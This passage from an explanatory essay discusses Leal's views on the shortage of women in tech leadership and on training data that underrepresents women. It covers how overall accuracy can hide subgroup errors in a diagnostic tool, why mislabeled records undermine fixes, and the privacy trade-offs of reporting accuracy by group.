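Leal traced the shortage of women leaders to the start of their careers, but this can explain only part of it. If women are 30% of graduates and far less than 30% of senior managers decades later, either the earlier classes had fewer women or companies lost or passed over the women they hired. Margaret Mitchell had told Leal and her co-authors in 2021 that companies struggle to keep staff from underrepresented groups, a problem that recruiting more women to computer science courses would not solve. Leal did call for a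 strategy that deals with the several causes together.

She said that in the technology itself "it all comes down to data", because the data available to train AI do not represent women and diverse populations well. A model learns patterns from past cases, so it has less to learn from when a group is scarce in the records. An overall accuracy score can hide the resulting errors. Suppose a company tests a diagnostic tool on 800 men and 200 women, and the tool is right for 95% of the men and 75% of the women. Its overall accuracy is 91%, although it is wrong about one woman in four.

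More data on women would help only if the records are correct. If doctors often missed a disease in women, the records will list many sick women as healthy, and a model trained on those records will repeat the mistake. Adding 100,000 more such records would make the model more confident in its wrong predictions. Someone would have to establish which of the women were really ill, which is slow, expensive work that a company has little reason to do unless a regulator or a buyer insists. This connects Leal's views on data with her views on accountability, since a regulator could refuse to approve a diagnostic tool until the company reports its accuracy for women and men separately, measured against reliable diagnoses.

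Such a rule would also raise privacy concerns, the subject of her OECD.AI expert group. A company can compare results for different groups only if it knows which patients belong to each. European data protection law treats ethnicity and health as especially sensitive information and restricts their use. A hospital that removes ethnicity from its records before sharing them gives its patients more privacy, but the company that receives the records can't check whether its tool works equally well for every ethnic group.
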